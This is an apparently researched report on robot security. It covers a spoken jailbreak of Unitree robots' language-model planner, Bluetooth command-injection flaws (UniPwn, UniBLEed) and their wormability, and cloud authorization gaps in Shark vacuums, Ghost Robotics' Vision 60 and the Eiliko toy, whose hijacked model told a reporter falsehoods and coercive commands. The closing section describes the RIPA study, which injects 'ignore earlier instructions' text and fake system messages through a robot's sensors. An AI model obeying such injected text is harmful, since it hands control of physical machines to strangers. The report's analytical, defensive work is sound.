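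Qu and colleagues call the attack both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. "Jailbreak" seems the better word, because the sentence reached the robot through the channel meant for orders. The distinction affects the choice of defence, since a filter that looks for instructions on signs and labels would not stop spoken commands from a person or a loudspeaker.

A planner restricted to a fixed list of movements, like the 12 skills of Fumoto and colleagues' household robot, limits the damage more firmly. Even an attacker who persuaded it to follow any command could not read the robot's stored files, change its passwords or install software that remains after the conversation, unless one of the skills allowed it. Designers can also enforce limits outside the planner, such as a maximum speed near people, but an attacker with root access may be able to remove those too.

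A fixed list can still include dangerous movements. The Russian press report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) describes a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 in which a Go2 attacked a person after someone talked to it. Fixed lists are also inconvenient, since an engineer has to add a skill for each new kind of task. A reasonable compromise is to let the model write code but run it in an isolated environment that can call only approved movement functions. The model could then combine movements in ways nobody had planned, but its code could not reach the operating system unless the isolation failed.

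### Did one robot take over another?

The press retellings agree that a hijacked robot took over an offline one, but they differ on the wireless link. Fanatical Futurist specifies NFC, which is used in contactless payment cards. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* refers only to short-range wireless signals. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* quotes the site Interesting Engineering, which also doesn't specify the link and credits Yicai for its account of the demonstration. But Qiao's English report for Yicai doesn't contain that account. Landes names Bluetooth and describes one infected robot compromising every compatible robot in range.

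These accounts probably share a small number of sources, so the fact that several sites repeat the story adds little to its credibility.

NFC (near-field communication) is the least likely of the links. It normally works over a few centimetres, so the two robots would have had to be almost touching. In the abstract for the Hamburg talk, Qu and colleagues list the wireless links they attacked as Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi and the handheld remote's radio, without mentioning NFC. But they also use the phrase "near-field radios", and a reporter or translator could easily have turned a similar phrase into "near-field communication".

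Bluetooth is a better candidate, because other researchers had disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in Unitree robots in September 2025. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes that flaw as wormable across several models. Landes may be describing it rather than the flaw used at GEEKCon. The remote's radio link is also possible, if the first robot had hardware that could transmit on it.

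The second robot was also offline, so the same spoken sentence probably didn't work on both. ChatGPT runs on its maker's servers, and a G1 without an internet connection probably couldn't have interpreted the sentence. (Qu and colleagues call the agent "on-device", but this may refer only to the program that connects the robot to the model.) If the second takeover happened as reported, it probably relied on a different flaw, which would fit GEEKCON's reference to several. The headlines about a single voice command spreading through a group of robots would then be misleading, because the voice command would have compromised only the first robot, and an ordinary wireless flaw would have let the attack spread. Switching off voice control would still leave a fleet exposed to the wireless flaw.

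No first-hand source confirms the robot-to-robot step. GEEKCON, Qiao and the abstract for the Hamburg talk all leave it out, although it would have been the most striking result in any of them. The Bluetooth flaw makes it plausible, and the press version is detailed enough that something like it probably did happen on stage. The three-minute figure is not a sound basis for estimating how fast an attack would spread through a real fleet, because it describes at most one takeover, by people who had prepared it, with the robots presumably already in position. heise online's report also describes a network of thousands of hijacked robots under one attacker's control, but explicitly as a theoretical scenario.

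The Hamburg results suggest that an attack could also spread from robot to robot by speech alone, though none of these accounts reports a test of this. An attacker who controls a G1's loudspeaker could make it speak the jailbreak sentence to the next G1, much as the Echo in the previous section gave commands to itself. The second robot would have to be online, listening and close enough to hear clearly. If this worked, blocking Bluetooth or the radio remote would not stop the attack from spreading.

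### Unitree's response

Unitree responded to the radio finding by saying that only the next generation of hardware can fix the flaw, according to heise online. Robots already sold will therefore have it for as long as they are used. The researchers say more than 50,000 units have been sold. The owner of an existing G1 can try to keep strangers out of radio range, which is difficult in a public place, or disable the receiver if the robot allows it.

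heise online gives no reply from Unitree about the voice or cloud flaws. Both should be easier to repair, since they are in software. The maker could fix the cloud service for every customer at once, and could reduce the language-model program's privileges with an ordinary update.

Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025. Qiao found that its competitors Deep Robotics and EngineAI had not yet done so. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Yicai that the weaknesses reflect the industry's stage of development. About 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024, and makers often shipped such robots with remote login and low-level control switched on to make debugging easier. Makers of mature products such as cars usually turn these functions off.

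This explanation is reasonable for the open interfaces, but less so for the radio link. Unitree protected its control software from copying and modification with a custom virtual machine, a kind of simulated processor with about 80 instructions of its own. That took a lot of engineering, yet the same robot accepted commands over an unencrypted radio link. The researchers' complaint that Unitree put its intellectual property ahead of its users' security therefore seems fair.

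Fanatical Futurist reports that Qu advises manufacturers to run scanning tools during development and then have specialists attack the finished product. The second step matters more for a robot that takes spoken orders. A scanner can find a known software bug, but it may well miss a language model with too many privileges, because every component could be working as intended. Researchers have continued to find vulnerabilities despite the new department. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published another way to gain root access to a G1, this time over Bluetooth and without a password.

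## Bluetooth flaws that let one Unitree robot take over another

Two published Bluetooth flaws could allow the kind of robot-to-robot takeover that the press reported from GEEKCon. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn on 20 September 2025. Olivier Laflamme disclosed UniBLEed on 27 August 2026, after testing it between two physical robots. Both flaws are in the service that owners use to connect a new robot to their Wi-Fi.

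### Why robots have a Bluetooth setup service

A new robot needs the local Wi-Fi password but usually has no keyboard for entering it. Many makers have the owner use a phone app to send the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range, low-power radio. This setup service is hard to secure because it has to accept a message from a phone that has never connected to the robot before, when the robot may have no internet connection to help verify the sender.

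The robot could still require proof that the sender has physical access to it, such as pressing a button on its body or entering a code printed inside its battery cover. Once it is on a network, it could refuse new Wi-Fi details until the owner puts it back into setup mode. It should also limit the length of the network name and password and treat both only as data, so that nothing in them can run as a command.

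### UniPwn

UniPwn combined three faults. The robots accepted only encrypted Bluetooth messages, but Unitree had written the same encryption keys into every robot's software. Anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could send valid messages to all the others. Makris had published the keys on X in July 2025, two months before the full disclosure.

The second fault was a weak identity check. The robot checked for a fixed value that was the same on every unit, so anyone with the shared keys could pass as an authorised user. The third was a software command injection flaw. The robot passed the Wi-Fi name and password to the operating system without checking them, so a command hidden in either would run with root access.

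Fixing only the third fault would have reduced the problem, but a stranger could still have moved the robot onto a different Wi-Fi network. A sound identity check would have kept strangers out altogether.

The flaw affected two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes this to shared code. (A CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw.) The firmware, or built-in software, of all Unitree models descends from MIT Cheetah.

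Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only rebooted a robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also hide a program that runs when the robot starts, sends out the robot's data and prevents the owner from installing new firmware. If so, a later update might not fix a robot that an attacker had already compromised. Makris was particularly worried about a Go2 that Nottinghamshire police in Britain had begun testing. The researchers tried to warn the force before going public, but got no reply.

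The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. It did not say which flaws it had fixed. Makris, who had earlier found a backdoor in another Unitree robot, the Go1, asked whether the company was introducing such vulnerabilities on purpose or through sloppy development. The evidence is consistent with sloppy development, since a deliberate backdoor would not need to be open to anyone within Bluetooth range.

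Other makers' robots may well be no more secure. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) criticised the G1's encryption and found that the robot could act as a covert surveillance device, but also called its security architecture "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics". Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security firm Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy.

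### What had changed by UniBLEed

Unitree became more responsive to vulnerability reports after UniPwn. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how Laflamme reported two other flaws in the Go2 that October. The security team answered within a day, and on 19 November the company launched an official programme for reporting vulnerabilities. However, a researcher at a Chinese security lab posted a private link to the technical report on X. Laflamme had given the link only to Unitree, so the researcher should not have had it. Laflamme believes the post itself was an honest mistake.

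Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the standard G1, and found two ways to gain root access to the computer that controls the robot's walking. One starts over Bluetooth (CVE-2026-76640) and the other over the local network (CVE-2026-76639).

The Bluetooth attack shows that Unitree had improved its security. The attacker now needed a key specific to each robot, so knowing one robot's secret no longer gave access to all the others. The robot would release that key only in an encrypted form that Unitree's cloud service could decrypt.

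The weakness had moved to the cloud service that supplied the robots' keys. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the service checked that a request for a key came from a valid Unitree account, but not that the account owned the robot. Accounts were free, so a stranger could open one and obtain the key to somebody else's G1. This missing authorization check made the service a confused deputy, because it used its own privileges to unlock keys for people who had no right to them.

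The robot's setup service also still had serious faults. It accepted the first Bluetooth messages without pairing, the step in which two devices agree to trust each other, and continued to mishandle Wi-Fi details nearly a year after UniPwn. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists an unsafe script and a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to an area of memory than fits, overwriting whatever is next to it. An attacker could use the overflow to run a command as root.

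| | UniPwn | UniBLEed (Bluetooth attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | G1 EDU; others unconfirmed |
| Key | Same on every robot | Tied to one robot, but available from the cloud to any account |
| Mishandled input | Wi-Fi details run as a command | Wi-Fi details overflow memory, which leads to a command |
| Internet needed for the attack | Apparently not | Yes, to obtain the key |
| Reported robot-to-robot test | None | Two robots in one room |

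The network attack uses a path traversal flaw that is unrelated to the setup service. In this type of flaw, a program lets the sender of a file choose a location outside the folder where the file belongs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives this attack a severity of 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the Bluetooth attack. The Bluetooth attack probably scores lower because it is harder to carry out. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates it as highly complex. Such scores describe an attack on one device and do not measure how far it could spread, so they aren't enough for a fleet operator to decide what to repair first.

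The CVE entries cover only the G1 EDU, up to firmware 1.5.2. Some accounts overstate which robots are affected. For example, Paganini (2026) writes in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the attack works on any G1 within Bluetooth range. The standard G1 may share the flaws, but The Hacker News found no confirmation that they affect other Unitree robots.

Laflamme points out that an attacker with root access could spy through the G1's cameras and microphones, or switch off its collision detection. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), enough to injure a child it walks into. Laflamme describes these attacks as possibilities, not test results.

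### How strong is the evidence for "wormable"?

A flaw is wormable if an attack can spread from one compromised machine to the next without a person's help. A Bluetooth attack can spread this way between robots only if the compromised robot can send it with its own radio, has or can get any keys it needs, and is within range of another vulnerable robot.

The keys UniPwn needed were easy to obtain because they were the same on every robot. Makris and Finisterre said an infected robot could scan for others and compromise them automatically. Their reasoning is sound, but their published demonstration only rebooted a robot, and none of the accounts describes one robot infecting another.

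The official ratings for UniPwn disagree on whether an attacker could automate the attack, which a worm would have to do. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists the attack as not automatable, while Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-60017* (2025) lists a closely related injection flaw in the same four models as automatable. The two flaws involve different scripts, but this hardly seems enough to justify opposite ratings. Makris and Finisterre's technical argument is better evidence than either rating.

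The evidence for UniBLEed is stronger, because Laflamme tried it on two G1 robots in one room. It is also better evidence for robot-to-robot takeover than the press accounts of GEEKCon, because a named researcher published the technical details. But the test covered only a single step between two machines. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) describes the attack as spreading from each G1 to the next "indefinitely", which goes well beyond what that test can show.

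A simple formula shows what is missing. Let n be the number of other robots that come within range of an infected one, v the share of them that are vulnerable and p the chance that an attack on a vulnerable robot works. The average number of robots that each infected robot goes on to infect is then

R = n × v × p.

An outbreak can keep growing only while R, the average number of robots each infected robot infects, is above 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 12 robots come within range (n), a quarter of them are vulnerable (v) and half of the attacks work (p). R is then 1.5, and the infection spreads. If updates reduce the vulnerable share to a tenth, R falls to 0.6, and the outbreak probably dies out after a few robots. Laflamme's test shows that p can be above zero, but it doesn't measure n or v in a real fleet. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly says that UniPwn's spread in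 practice depends on how operators configure and patch their robots.

In a home with one robot, n is usually zero. It could be high in a laboratory or warehouse with dozens of Unitree machines, and a delivery robot that visits several buildings could carry an infection between them. In a mixed fleet, another maker's forklifts would not be infected because they don't run Unitree's firmware, but they might still act on a false message from an infected robot they trust.

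To spread as a worm, UniBLEed needed a request to Unitree's cloud for each new robot, so Unitree could stop the attack everywhere by changing one service. Unitree could also have looked for accounts used to request keys for many different robots. UniPwn didn't rely on a central service, so stopping it meant updating every robot.

### Has either attack spread outside a test?

None of these sources documents either attack spreading between robots outside a test. The headline of Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert* suggests otherwise, but the opening summary describes only what the UniBLEed flaws allow an attacker to do. HOL Guard's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* (2026), whose sources were last checked on 11 October 2026, does not mark the Bluetooth flaw as known to be exploited. For UniPwn, both GCVE and Exploit Intel record only a proof of concept,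 a demonstration that an attack is possible.

Security companies have a commercial reason to make warnings sound urgent. "Active exploitation" should mean that someone has attacked a real victim, so an alert that uses the phrase should include a date, a type of victim or some trace that other owners can look for.

The lack of reported cases is only moderately reassuring. Few owners are likely to inspect a robot's software, and an attacker spying through its cameras would want to keep it walking normally. A large outbreak that made robots misbehave would be much harder to miss.

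### The repair record

Unitree repaired the cloud service first. It added the missing check that an account requesting a robot's key owns that robot. Laflamme's timeline, quoted by Paganini, places the repair between 1 July and 6 August 2026, and The Hacker News dates it to July. Owners didn't have to install anything, and Laflamme confirmed that the change stops the demonstrated attack. Unitree paid a $5,000 reward for the two attacks, and Laflamme described working with the company as close to ideal.

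The change did not fix the robots, so at the time of the disclosure the Bluetooth attack still worked for someone whose account was linked to the target robot or who already had its key. This might include a former employee whose account was still linked, or anyone who had collected keys before July.

Fixing the flaws on the robot required new firmware. The Hacker News could not verify any fixed version when it reported on the flaws on 28 August. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and that Laflamme had not checked it. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but HOL Guard still listed no fix in October. Owners should install the update, though no outside researcher has confirmed that it works.

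It is also unclear whether Unitree has fully fixed UniPwn. The company announced fixes in September 2025, but Posch (2026) reports in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* that Benn Jordan, who makes videos about technology, could still run commands through the Wi-Fi password field of a Unitree robot dog in May 2026. Posch doesn't give the firmware version, so the fix may have been incomplete or the robot may have been running old software. Old software would still be a concern, because most owners probably pay less attention to security than Jordan does.

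One of the Go2 flaws that Laflamme reported in October 2025 let other devices on the network send programs to the robot, which ran them as root. Unitree released patches in version 1.1.13 in February 2026, but Laflamme expects this flaw to remain in the EDU version because researchers buy that version to program it. A laboratory can reasonably accept that risk on an isolated network, but the same robot would be a poor choice for a shared warehouse.

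Unitree's update process is also vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that an unauthorised person could alter the company's firmware updates and that the robots would accept the altered versions as genuine. In February 2026, the problem appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products. Updating is still the main remedy, but owners need to be careful about where an update comes from.

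Slow or unconfirmed repairs are common in robotics. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a public database of robot flaws, launched in December 2026, in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific entries (about 50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to connect Unitree robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth. BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots* also recommends disabling Bluetooth. This would remove the channel that both attacks use but make the robot harder to set up again. Ordinary owners may also find Bluetooth difficult to disable, since Mayoral-Vilches says that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

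### Why a language-model filter would not have helped

A filter on a language model inspects text entering or leaving the model. In both Bluetooth attacks, the hostile input went from the radio to the setup program and then to the operating system. It never passed through the model, so the filter could not have caught it. A Unitree robot without a language model would have been just as vulnerable.

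UniBLEed's network attack is easier to mistake for prompt injection, because the path traversal flaw is in the G1's chatbot software. The software accepts documents for the chatbot to draw on, but it failed to control where on the robot it saved them. A filter that checked all of a document's text could have found nothing wrong, because the flaw was in how ordinary code handled the file's name.

OffSeq's *A security vulnerability has been detected in Unitree Robotics Unitree Go2* (2026) describes a more recent Go2 flaw that is closer to the language model. A function in the robot's chat software sets the speaker volume and passes the requested value to the operating system unsafely. Unitree confirmed the flaw, and version 1.1.11.5 fixes it. OffSeq rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10, although an attack requires some action by a user. It reports no known exploitation. A volume setting is only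 a number, so a program that rejects anything else would stop all such attacks. If the model chooses the volume when somebody asks the robot to speak up, a filter on its output might also catch some of them.

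## Robot vacuums and robot dogs that accepted commands from the wrong sender

Unitree's cloud service released a robot's key without checking who owned the robot. In July 2026, a researcher known as tokay0 disclosed a similar gap in the cloud service behind Shark robot vacuums. Someone with one vacuum's credentials could send commands to another over the internet, without the two being within Bluetooth range.

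### How a Shark vacuum receives its orders

When an owner starts the vacuum from a phone, the command goes to a cloud broker, which passes it to the robot. SharkNinja, the American company that makes the vacuums, uses a broker run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS divides its data centres into geographical regions, and each vacuum connects to the broker in one region.

The broker keeps a separate record for each vacuum, containing its settings and any commands sent to it. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares this record to a private inbox. To connect, the vacuum proves its identity with a digital certificate and a secret key stored on the device.

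The broker also needs to limit each vacuum to reading and writing its own mailbox. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, SharkNinja never restricted the certificate to the device carrying it. Anyone who extracted one vacuum's certificate could therefore read messages from the whole fleet in that region and put commands in other vacuums' mailboxes.

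Authentication therefore worked as intended, but authorization was missing. Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their flaws), gave this diagnosis to Rogerson (2026) in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*. Shuttleworth considers it a common design mistake to trust a device broadly once it has proved its identity.

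Orders such as "start" and "return to the dock" would have allowed only modest damage, but the mailbox could also carry operating-system commands, which a program on the vacuum ran with root access. This seems to have been a built-in feature, perhaps for maintenance. An attacker could therefore send commands directly, without hiding them in other data such as the Wi-Fi details that UniPwn used.

Some summaries misidentify the fault. *Hack one Shark vacuum & control millions of them* (it4sec) mentions the broad permissions but ends by advising makers not to use hardcoded credentials, meaning secrets written into a product's software. That advice fits a robot lawnmower described by the security firm IOActive (2026). Every mower in the fleet had the same credentials, and after compromising one device and then the maker's broker, the testers could command any of 267 connected robots. Giving each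 mower its own credentials would have helped, though it would not have been a complete fix. Each Shark vacuum already had its own certificate, which didn't help because the broker accepted any badly configured certificate for every vacuum's mailbox.

### Two vacuums tested, 1.5 million observed

tokay0 tested the attack on physical robots. The researcher took apart a Shark vacuum, extracted its certificate, and used it to run commands on a second vacuum of a different model. CyberInsider reports that tokay0 could also control a vacuum's movement this way. The second vacuum gave up a live view from its camera, and the tested devices stored maps of the home and the Wi-Fi password without encryption. tokay0 owned both vacuums.

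This is strong evidence that one Shark vacuum's identity could be used to command another. Extracting the certificate required physical access to a vacuum, but the attacker could use one bought in a shop. The attacker also had to know or guess the target's serial number, which was probably not difficult, since the same certificate let its holder see serial numbers.

The much larger figures in the headlines come from watching that traffic. Over 24 hours in one AWS region, tokay0 saw more than 10.5 million messages from 1,517,605 different serial numbers. Replies linked to the command feature came from 673,816 of those serial numbers (44%).

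The larger figure counts vacuums that communicated with the broker that day, as a vacuum does in normal use, and the smaller one counts vacuums that appeared to have the command feature. Neither counts hacked machines. Tom's Hardware writes that the vacuums in the smaller count replied to "a command probe", which suggests that tokay0 prompted them, while Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says tokay0 observed devices without testing them individually. On either account, a reply suggests that a vacuum could process such commands but doesn't show that tokay0 took control of it.

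The smaller figure is still a useful rough guide to how many vacuums were at risk in that region. tokay0 cautioned that it was hard to tell which devices had the badly configured certificates, and CyberInsider reports that one Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions. But those permissions limit what someone holding a vacuum's certificate can send. An attacker could not have used a strict certificate to command other vacuums, but the vacuum it came from might still have obeyed a command sent with another certificate. Because an attacker needed only one badly configured certificate, the number of vacuums at risk depends more on how many would run a command than on how many had such certificates.

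tokay0 believes the true number was higher, and titled the disclosure *No Shark is Safe: Millions of Shark Vacuums are Vulnerable to RCE*. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running one's own commands on somebody else's machine.) "Millions" is plausible but goes beyond what tokay0 observed. Malwarebytes puts the number of AWS regions at 39, but multiplying by 39 would be a mistake, because the published accounts don't establish how many of them SharkNinja uses. Each certificate also worked only in its own region, so an attacker who wanted to reach every Shark vacuum would have needed a certificate from each region.

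### Was the flaw still open?

Several articles call the flaw unpatched, while others report that SharkNinja fixed it. They disagree mainly because they appeared on different days.

tokay0 reported the flaw to SharkNinja on 1 March 2026. The company acknowledged the report on 12 March, said on 27 April that it was reviewing it, and on 3 July promised to finish by 10 July. It missed that date, and tokay0 published on 13 July. Malwarebytes correctly described the flaw as unpatched on 17 July, although it was wrong to add that SharkNinja had known for more than six months. It had been about four and a half.

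Rogerson and tokay0 both date the fix to 20 July. On the same day, Mirchandani (2026) still described the flaw as open in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*. On 21 July, Tom's Hardware added SharkNinja's statement that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability", but left "unpatched" in its headline. A reader who finds these articles today could easily conclude that the vacuums are still exposed to this attack, which is almost certainly no longer true.

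In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal found an authorization flaw in the cloud service for DJI's Romo vacuums that exposed about 6,700 of them. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* recounts that a DJI spokesperson told The Verge the company had already fixed the flaw. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed that thousands of the robots were still sending live data. DJI later acknowledged a problem with how its servers checked permissions and described two patches. It also noted that it had always encrypted the connections, but encryption protects messages on their way to the server and doesn't control who the server lets read them.

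SharkNinja took 141 days to fix a flaw that it could repair by narrowing the permissions in its own AWS account, with no new firmware and no work from owners. It may have needed time to make sure the narrower rules wouldn't disconnect working vacuums, but the fix arrived a week after tokay0 went public, which suggests publicity helped. According to tokay0, SharkNinja had played down the flaw's severity and questioned whether it deserved a CVE number.

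Because the repair was in the cloud, the program that runs commands is presumably still on the vacuums. The broker no longer delivers a stranger's commands, but an intruder who took over SharkNinja's cloud account might still be able to use the program. Removing it, or limiting it to a short list of maintenance tasks, would reduce that risk.

There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against Shark's customers. The best place to look would be the broker's records, if SharkNinja kept them, since a vacuum that sends messages to other vacuums should be easy to spot. SharkNinja didn't say in its statement whether it checked.

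### A robot dog that asked for no login

The American company Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory published on 27 July 2026, describes an administration page that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could use without logging in.

From there, a stranger could watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and operate the emergency stop. There is no reasonable case for letting anyone drive the robot, though there is one for letting anyone stop a dangerous machine, which is why factory equipment often has a large red stop button in plain view.

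Shark's broker identified each vacuum by its certificate, so SharkNinja could fix the problem by writing a better access rule. The Vision 60's page didn't identify who sent a request, so Ghost Robotics would have to add authentication before it could enforce any rule about who may steer the robot.

A related flaw affected robots that already had a legitimate operator. Someone with a modified version of the control app could join a live session, watch the video and send some commands, while the real operator stayed connected and noticed nothing. If the robot walks into someone, the operator may seem responsible to investigators, because theirs was the only controller anybody knew about. The robot should accept commands from one controller at a time and alert the operator when another device connects.

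The remaining flaw in the advisory could let an attacker on the local network get between the operator and the robot, disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE attributes this to the messages lacking cryptographic protection. The advisory rates all three flaws as high severity and lists none as exploited. It does not describe the tests behind these findings.

All of this requires access to the robot's network, which may not be hard to get. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) reported that the control app contained Wi-Fi credentials that an attacker could recover, and that the robot gave network access to any device plugged into its ports. It also described how an attacker could record genuine traffic between the control tablet and the robot, copy it, and then send commands while posing as the tablet, over either Wi-Fi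 or a mobile phone network. It is unclear whether these older flaws, which INCIBE reported in version 0.27.2, are still present alongside the newer ones in version 5.5.0 of the app.

INCIBE listed no solution in either advisory. vuln.today, an automated vulnerability tracker, reports that a patch from the maker is available for the flaw that lets a second controller join, but INCIBE is the better source because it coordinated the disclosure. On 4 December, Modern Robotics & A.I. still described the 2026 flaws as unfixed, citing INCIBE's advisory. Ghost Robotics could have released an update since July without INCIBE recording it, but an owner shouldn't assume so unless the company gives a version number and says which flaws that version fixes.

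Nobody has reported a robot taking over a Vision 60, but in a mixed fleet, the Vision 60's page would not have distinguished a technician's laptop from another firm's cleaning machine on the same network. If the machines have to share a building, the Vision 60 should have its own network.

### When the maker's server gives the order

Another case involving Azdoufal, in October 2026, concerned Eiliko, a small talking companion robot that uses a language model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises The Verge's investigation. Azdoufal could get into the maker's servers without a stolen certificate or access to the robot's network, and could read 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots, apparently all those in active use. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

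Azdoufal could also change what a robot said, and a reporter tested this on a physical Eiliko bought in August. After Azdoufal altered the robot's memory and the way its language model responded, the robot called the reporter Martha, insisted the Earth was flat, and claimed the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, and it advised against getting into a stranger's car. But in a later test, the robot gave the reporter sexually explicit and coercive commands.

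The 68,000 figure calls for the same caution as Shark's 1.5 million. It counts the robots whose data Azdoufal could apparently reach, while the published test of changed behaviour involved the reporter's robot. Azdoufal said an attacker could change the whole fleet at once, which is credible if the same server functions control every Eiliko, but testing this on other people's children would have been wrong.

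Checks on the robots probably would not have helped, because the robots trusted their makers' cloud services completely and could be no more secure than those services. An Eiliko could correctly verify that it was connected to Energize Lab's server and still receive the attacker's changes, because they came from that server. Similarly, the Shark vacuums received their commands through SharkNinja's genuine broker.

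One defence would be to require approval from a second system, which an intruder on the main server can't control, before the robot accepts important changes. For a toy, a parent could confirm any change to the robot's stored instructions on their phone. Frequent confirmations would be a nuisance if the robot updated its memory after every conversation, so the maker would have to separate ordinary memories from the instructions that govern its behaviour.

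An attacker might also use Eiliko's loudspeaker to command a voice-controlled device in the same room, as the recordings did with Amazon's Echo. The Verge's tests, as TechSpot describes them, covered only what the toy said to a person.

### What a database of flaws can and cannot show

These cases don't show how common such faults are. A public database gives a broader picture, and it lists a confirmed fix for only about half of robot flaws. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened the database on 2 December 2026 to collect published flaws in robots, drones, and the AI software they run on. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

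Of 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by a user. A fix is confirmed for 127 (49.8%). The group judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, which it presents as its own analysis, not a count of attacks. In the larger set of 1,134 records, which includes drones and AI software, 897 describe flaws that could be exploited over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe flaws that required someone to touch the hardware.

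The Shark flaw shows why the distinction between physical and remote access can mislead. An attacker had to open up one vacuum to get the certificate, but could then reach everyone else's over the internet. For a fleet, it matters whether an attacker has to touch the victim's robot or can buy another of the same model.

The 65.5% figure is the share of recorded flaws that can be exploited over a network without a login, not the share of robots that can be attacked this way. The database includes only flaws that somebody looked for, found and made public. Researchers tend to look at robots they can afford. They also have good reason to concentrate on remote attacks, which are more serious and more likely to earn a reward, so remotely exploitable flaws probably make up a larger share of the records than of all existing flaws.

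Counting records also ignores how many machines each one affects. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a database has ten records. Nine describe flaws that require physical access, each in a different laboratory robot with 100 units in use, and the tenth describes a remote flaw in a vacuum with 600,000 units. Only 10% of the records are remote, but the remote flaw affects

600,000 / (600,000 + 9 × 100) ≈ 99.9%

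of the machines. With the numbers reversed, the database would make robots look much more exposed than they are.

INCIBE's two advisories gave the Vision 60, a specialised robot dog, six CVE numbers, while the Shark vacuum flaw had none when tokay0 disclosed it. A count based on CVE numbers could therefore include the robot dog six times and omit a flaw that may have affected hundreds of thousands of vacuums. Ranking makers by their number of CVE records would be worse, because a company that pays researchers and publishes what they find would look less secure than one that ignores them.

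The figure for fixes, 49.8%, is probably the most useful of the group's results. It measures how often someone could document a repair, which helps buyers compare products, but it doesn't show what share of robots in use are safe. A maker may have quietly repaired a robot whose record has no confirmed evidence of a fix, especially if the repair was in the cloud, and owners may never have installed a documented fix on thousands of robots.

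The database's backers also have a stake in the subject. VicOne, a firm that works on robot security and helped build the database, calls the community "vendor-neutral". But according to the group's own description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, researchers from VicOne's LAB R7 organise its Robotic Hacking Village. This doesn't cast doubt on the plain counts, which others can check in the open database, but the group's judgement that 81 records are a physical danger would benefit from a second opinion.

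To estimate how many robots have such flaws, testers would have to choose models at random, weight them by sales, and try the same attacks on each. IOActive took a small step in that direction when it tested a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot and found serious weaknesses in all three. But three products are far too few to represent the industry, and a fair sample would also have to include the expensive industrial machines that independent researchers seldom get to take apart.

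## Prompt injection through a single robot's sensors

In the Unitree, Shark and Ghost Robotics cases, an attacker had to reach the robot by radio, over a network or through its maker's cloud. If a robot's language-model planner reads signs or listens to speech, the attacker may need only a printed notice or a loudspeaker. In *RIPA* (June 2026), Nima Dorzhiev of Pennsylvania State University tried to misdirect a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, through its camera, microphone and range sensor.

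### How the simulated robot took its orders

The robot's software reads the words on an object and publishes them on a ROS 2 topic. The planner receives these words and outputs an action label, such as a move to zone A or zone B. For spoken orders, a speech recogniser replaces the text reader and the rest stays the same.

The genuine order was always to go to zone A. Each attack added words meant to send the robot to zone B, and Dorzhiev counted the attack as a success if the robot moved toward zone B. The first of the three variants was an explicit command to the planner to ignore its earlier instructions. The other two imitated the formatting of system messages so that the added words might seem to come from the robot's own software.

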